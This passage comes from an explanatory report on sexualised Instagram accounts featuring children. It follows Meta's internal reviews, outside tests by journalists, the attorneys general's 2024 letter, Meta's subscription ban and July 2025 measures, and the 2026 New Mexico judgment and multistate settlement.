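The Journal's November 2023 test checked Instagram's recommendations directly, using accounts that followed only young athletes and influencers. Instagram showed them risqué videos of children alongside sexual videos of adults, according to Fox Business' *Instagram’s algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*. The reporters set up the test after noticing how many of the children's followers were adult men, as Deseret News (2023) also reported. Following accounts is closer to normal Instagram use than running ads, but this test measured what the app shows someone who already follows children, while the ads measured which users the app showed a child to.

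### Comparing the outside evidence with the staff reviews

The reporters' evidence is consistent with the Meta staff's finding that subscribers were overwhelmingly male and often open about their sexual interest. Men dominated the audiences of many of the largest accounts, and the subscribers whose profiles the Journal could read often followed sexual content. The ad tests also make it more plausible that Instagram promoted these accounts to likely pedophiles, as the staff had found.

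The staff and the Times disagree more about the parents, probably because they studied different accounts. The staff looked at hundreds of accounts that sold subscriptions and found that some parents knew what their buyers wanted. The Times found subscriptions on only dozens of the accounts it examined, and most of the parents in its investigation were trying to keep such men away.

Only Meta could see private messages, saved posts and records of which accounts its software had recommended to whom. It also had the list of subscribers. The reporters saw the Telegram groups and heard from parents about what happened after they asked Meta for help. Published descriptions of the staff reviews include neither. The reporters could not match the men on Telegram to Meta's list, so it is unknown how many of those men were paying for subscriptions.

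## What officials demanded and what Meta changed

On 4 March 2024, eleven days after the two investigations appeared, 27 state attorneys general wrote to Jennifer Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer. Tim Griffin, the Arkansas Attorney General, signed first. The Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Moody Demands Meta Cease Child Exploitation on Instagram*, mentions "26 other attorneys general", which matches the letter. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN AG Skrmetti Champions Child Safety by Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2024) says Tennessee joined "a coalition of 27", which could be read as 28 in total.

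### The attorneys general's letter

Most of the letter's facts came from the Journal. The attorneys general cited its reporting on the two internal reviews, the registration proposal that Meta did not adopt, the screening that buyers could evade, and the banned account that had returned and been verified by Meta. They took less from the Times, mainly its report that men in online chat rooms praised Instagram as "a golden age for child exploitation" and a 2018 comment in which a top Facebook executive used the phrase "victim discovery service". The letter applies that phrase to Instagram alone, but the brackets in the quotation indicate that the original was plural, so the executive was probably talking about more than one platform.

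In their letter, the attorneys general demanded that Meta stop monetizing child exploitation and promoting exploitative content to anyone, and that it prohibit child-modeling accounts altogether, "like other content-monetizing platforms". The first demand is hard to apply because the letter doesn't define exploitative content, and Meta would presumably have said that it already banned such content. The second is much clearer, but the comparison with other platforms is overstated, since TikTok and YouTube had not banned these accounts altogether.

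In their letter, the attorneys general cited no statute and threatened no lawsuit, probably because the pictures were mostly legal. They argued that selling images of minors for sexual gratification was unacceptable even if no image was illegal. They also called the registration proposal from Meta's staff "anemic" and said Meta had failed to adopt it.

It is unclear whether Meta replied. Florida complained at the end of its press release that Meta "has yet to respond to Florida", but this appears to refer to an invitation the previous July for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to testify before a state council on human trafficking.

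### The 2024 ban on subscriptions and gifts

In early April 2024, about a month after the letter, Meta stopped allowing accounts that primarily feature children to offer subscriptions or receive gifts. Meta gave that date in an August statement to the Australian public broadcaster ABC. It had told ABC's investigative program Four Corners in May that it no longer allowed subscriptions to children's accounts.

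Meta seems to have given the ban little publicity. Its *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents* lists two other steps from April 2024, both against sextortion (blackmail over intimate pictures), but not the ban. The timeline covers only some of Meta's measures, so the company may have announced the ban elsewhere. Meta mentioned the ban in one sentence of a July 2025 post, calling it "last year's update".

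The ban followed public pressure from newspapers and attorneys general, but Meta gave no reason for it in either the August statement or the July 2025 post, and its own staff had been raising the problem since 2023. The pressure may have caused the decision, sped it up or made no difference.

The ban closely resembles an option Meta passed over in 2023, which was to bar subscriptions to accounts featuring child models, but it is broader. It also covers gifts, and it applies to all accounts that primarily feature children, whether or not the children are modeling. Reviewers therefore don't have to define modeling, but harmless accounts, such as one about a young violinist, also lose this income. The ban makes screening buyers much less important, because these parents can't sell subscriptions to anyone, including men the software failed to recognize.

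Meta's ban on payment tools for these accounts was far weaker than what the attorneys general had asked for. The accounts stayed up with their free pictures and followers, and Instagram could still recommend them. Meta also had to find the accounts before it could turn off their payment tools, and public descriptions of the ban don't mention a registration requirement, which would have helped Meta find them.

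### What ABC found four months later

On 9 August 2024 ABC News (Australia) (2024) reported that Instagram accounts featuring children were still selling subscriptions. Its staff and two child-safety advocates had needed only one day to find almost 50 of them, several of which featured Australian children. Prices ran from $1 to $30 a month. (If these are Australian dollars, the top price is about the same as the $19.99 that the Times had found in the United States.)

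Subscribers got extra photos and videos, which ABC found were often sexualized. They could also exchange direct messages with the accounts and watch subscriber-only live broadcasts. ABC's reporter watched one broadcast by a 14-year-old girl in which subscribers, many of them apparently men, commented on her appearance as she spoke. The ban had not yet ended this access to children, which made subscriptions more worrying than the pictures alone.

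Meta removed the subscription feature from the accounts after ABC reported them. ArnoldIT's blog post *Meta Shovels Assurances. Will Australia Like the Output?* (2024) quotes Meta's statement that it was acting on such accounts "whenever we become aware of them" and that enforcement of any new policy "can take time to fully roll out". This explanation is reasonable for the first weeks of a new rule but harder to accept after four months. It also does not fit well with Meta's earlier claim to Four Corners, reported in ABC News (Australia)'s *Social media giant Instagram is allowing parents to sell exclusive content* (2024), that it had stopped the practice.

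ABC's reporter inferred that Meta could not automatically recognize children's accounts and was removing subscriptions almost by hand, as people reported them. Meta's phrase about becoming aware of accounts is consistent with this, but ABC could not see Meta's systems. The check also doesn't establish what share of the banned accounts Meta had missed. Fifty would be a small share if Meta had already cut off several thousand accounts, but a large one if it had cut off only the hundreds its staff found in 2023. Even so, Meta knew which accounts had turned on subscriptions and could search those instead of all of Instagram, while about three people outside the company found almost 50 in a day without that list.

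### The July 2025 measures

Meta shifted its focus from payments to contact and discovery. The Star's *Meta launches new teen safety features, removes 635,000 accounts that sexualise children* (2025) dates this change to 23 July 2025. The new measures cover parent-run accounts and the accounts of adults who regularly share pictures of their own children. Meta said it would extend some protections from Teen Accounts, its restricted accounts for users aged 13 to 17, to both groups over the following months.

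Meta would first place these accounts automatically in its strictest message settings. In January 2024, Meta had described its strict default for younger teenagers as allowing messages only from people they follow or are already connected to. If the setting works the same way here, a stranger can no longer message a mother unless she follows him or they are already connected. This would help the many parents who spent hours dealing with unwanted men, but it would do little about a parent who wants to hear from them, because that parent can follow them back. Meta did not say whether parents could loosen the setting. A teenager under 16 needs a parent's permission to do so, but on a parent-run account the parent is already in charge.

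Meta would also turn on Hidden Words, a filter for offensive comments, by default. Parents could already block comments containing particular words, but the new default matters a great deal for those who have thousands of followers and have never opened the settings menu. The filter can remove an explicit remark about a girl's body but not a polite compliment from the same man, and someone whose comment is hidden may still look at every picture.

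Most importantly, Meta said it would avoid recommending parent-run accounts to potentially suspicious adults, and those adults to the accounts. It also said it would make it harder for each to find the other in search, and would hide the adults' comments on the accounts' posts. The recommendation change addresses a problem Meta's staff had found in 2023, when the software was promoting child-modeling accounts to likely pedophiles. Teenagers' own accounts had had a similar protection since 2021.

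It is unclear how much of this was new. Meta had already told the Times that it kept such adults away from accounts that mainly feature minors, and the July measures may have extended that system or only described it in more detail. Like the screening of buyers, they miss men with clean records on Meta's platforms. Meta also did not say that it would remove suspicious adults who already followed an account, and for a girl with 100,000 followers, those adults may be the larger problem.

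### Counting removed accounts

In the same post, Meta said that earlier in 2025 it had removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for leaving sexualized comments on, or requesting sexual images from, adult-managed accounts featuring children under 13. It removed another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to the first group. The Star's headline describes all 635,000 as accounts "that sexualise children", but Meta said this only of the first group.

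The figures show that Meta could find many accounts engaged in this behavior when its specialists looked for them, but not how many people were involved. There were nearly four linked accounts for every original one, which could mean that many men ran several accounts each, but Meta did not explain what counted as a link. It also did not say how many owners came back with new accounts or how many had paid for subscriptions before the ban, and there is no estimate of how many offending accounts it missed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a higher count next year meant better enforcement or more abuse.

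Meta said it had notified the people whose accounts these men had approached. It said it had also shared information through Lantern, a program in which technology companies alert one another to accounts that break their child-safety rules. Sharing is useful because the men often moved between services, as the Telegram groups had shown. Meta also said accounts featuring children were "overwhelmingly" used in benign ways, but it gave no figure for the rest.

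Some campaigners thought the approach was too weak. In October 2025 the Australian group Collective Shout (2025) called for a complete ban on adult-managed Instagram accounts featuring children under 13. This would remove the free pictures that the 2024 ban left up, and Meta would not have to identify every dangerous follower. It would also close the accounts of many families who have done nothing wrong, and it would not protect a 13-year-old whose mother runs her account. The case for a complete ban depends a lot on how well Meta's narrower measures work, and Meta has not published enough data to judge that.

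### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico did not sign the March 2024 letter, but its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had already sued Meta on 5 December 2023. The case went to trial in two phases in 2026. In the first, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In the second, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, and required the company to abate the nuisance to the extent of its contribution.

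The penalty has little to do with parent-run accounts. The judge told the jury to count people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. That count would exclude a child who appears in a parent's posts but never opens Instagram.

The nuisance ruling is more relevant, because the judge treated the sexual exploitation of children as part of the harm that Meta must abate. But the findings on recommendations concern accounts that minors themselves hold, and the judge did not discuss parent-run accounts in the findings of fact. The judge also wrote that the decision did not seek to prohibit specific content, which the First Amendment and a federal law on internet platforms protect. That reasoning would make it difficult to use this judgment to ban legal modeling pictures, but it leaves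 more room to challenge how Meta's software distributes them.

### The settlement with other states

Meta's larger agreement with the states followed on 26 August. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), it provides for payments of up to $17.1 billion and would end litigation over features that encouraged excessive use by minors, misleading statements about risk, and the collection of data from children under 13. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join, so the agreement covers 25 of the 27 states behind the 2024 letter. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

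Accounts of the settlement's legal status conflict. On the day of the announcement, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) described the settlement as proposed and subject to court approval. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* treats that same day as the date the court entered the judgment.

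The digital-rights group EFF (2026) quotes many of the terms in its critique. Within a year, Meta must estimate or verify the age of every user in the participating states and sort them into adults, teenagers and children under 13. Children under 13 lose their accounts, and teenagers get restricted accounts, with a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. except to messages.

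All of this depends on the user's age. A mother who runs her daughter's modeling account is an adult, so even a perfectly accurate check would classify the account as an adult's, and EFF finds that the settlement guarantees adults no direct benefit. Meta's old age check on sellers had the same weakness. The content limits don't help either, because they restrict what teenagers can see, not which adults can look at pictures of children.

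The settlement could still affect some parent-run accounts indirectly. Meta must monitor for users who have probably got past the age check, partly by looking at their conduct, which might expose an account that a girl runs herself under her mother's name. The monitoring might also flag an account that a parent actually runs, because the pictures make it look like a child's. The parent could then take another age check or appeal.

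PPC Land reports that the agreement preserves claims from state investigations that the Colorado attorney general listed in a letter of 25 August. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so it is unclear whether any of those investigations concern child-modeling accounts. Neither EFF nor JURIST describes a term that would make the 2024 ban on subscriptions and gifts legally binding. If there is none, Meta could reverse the ban without breaching the settlement.
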